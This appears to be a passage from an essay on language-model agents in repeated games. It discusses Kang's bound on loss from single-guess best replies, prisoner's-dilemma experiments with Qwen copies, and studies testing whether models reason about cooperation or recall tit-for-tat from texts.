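*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to language models. The original theorem assumes that players make the best reply to their beliefs, which language models do not do reliably. Kang instead assumes that a player draws one guess about the partner's strategy at random, with probabilities given by its beliefs, and makes the best reply to that guess.

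The loss from relying on a single guess, as a share of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, is at most the chance that two independent guesses would differ. For a player who thinks the partner is 90 per cent likely to play Grim and otherwise plays Always Defect, the bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 18 per cent. If the player is 99 per cent sure of Grim, it is about 2 per cent. If evidence eventually rules out every guess that would lead to a different best reply, the loss disappears and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The player's list of possible strategies must be finite and include the partner's actual strategy, which is the grain of truth condition again. In Kang's experiments, the researcher writes this list.

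The experiments used copies of one fairly small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, which played each other for at least 200 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the partner lost 5. Each copy was prompted to expect a partner who cooperates, answers exploitation with three rounds of defection and then forgives. Kang compared three procedures and measured how often both copies cooperated in rounds 190 to 200.

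| Procedure | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned from noisy results |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a move directly, with the model's own reasoning switched off | 0% | 0% |
| Predict the partner's next move, then reply to it | 0% | 15% |
| Name the partner's strategy, then simulate possible replies | 99.5% | 73% |

The middle procedure fails for the same reason as fictitious play. A player who looks only one round ahead doesn't account for how its move affects its partner's reply, so it defects even against a partner it expects to cooperate.

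The last procedure's success is less impressive than the figure makes it seem, because the model only had to pick a strategy from a list after the prompt had told it which one to expect. A separate program simulated the replies and chose the move. Kang presents this as a test of whether the players can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs. It does not show that they would form such beliefs on their own.

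### Learned from play or from texts

De Melo and colleagues disguised the game as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one, but the newer models still mentioned tit-for-tat by name when explaining their moves. Such explanations may not describe how a model chose its move. Even so, a model could use tit-for-tat because many writers recommend it, without working out that it earns higher payoffs. Its similarity to human players may then come from human writing, in which case it tells us little about limited reasoning in general. Q-learners learn directly from payoffs rather than from texts, so their response to p* is better evidence that simple trial and error is enough to produce that response.

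Researchers can separate reasoning from recall by changing the payoffs so that the familiar advice is wrong. De Melo and colleagues did this with a game in which each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often copying an uncooperative partner even though this lowered their own payoff. The newer ones cooperated in every round, so they were not simply applying Tit-for-Tat to anything that looked like a prisoner's dilemma. But spotting a move that is always better is much easier than judging whether cooperation is worth the risk.

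Testing that judgement requires varying δ and the reward for cooperation. An earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' paper varied both for two language models, including one from the GPT-3.5 family, and the models' cooperation rates did not respond. The experiments on newer models kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma fixed, so they do not show whether those models would cooperate less when p* is high.
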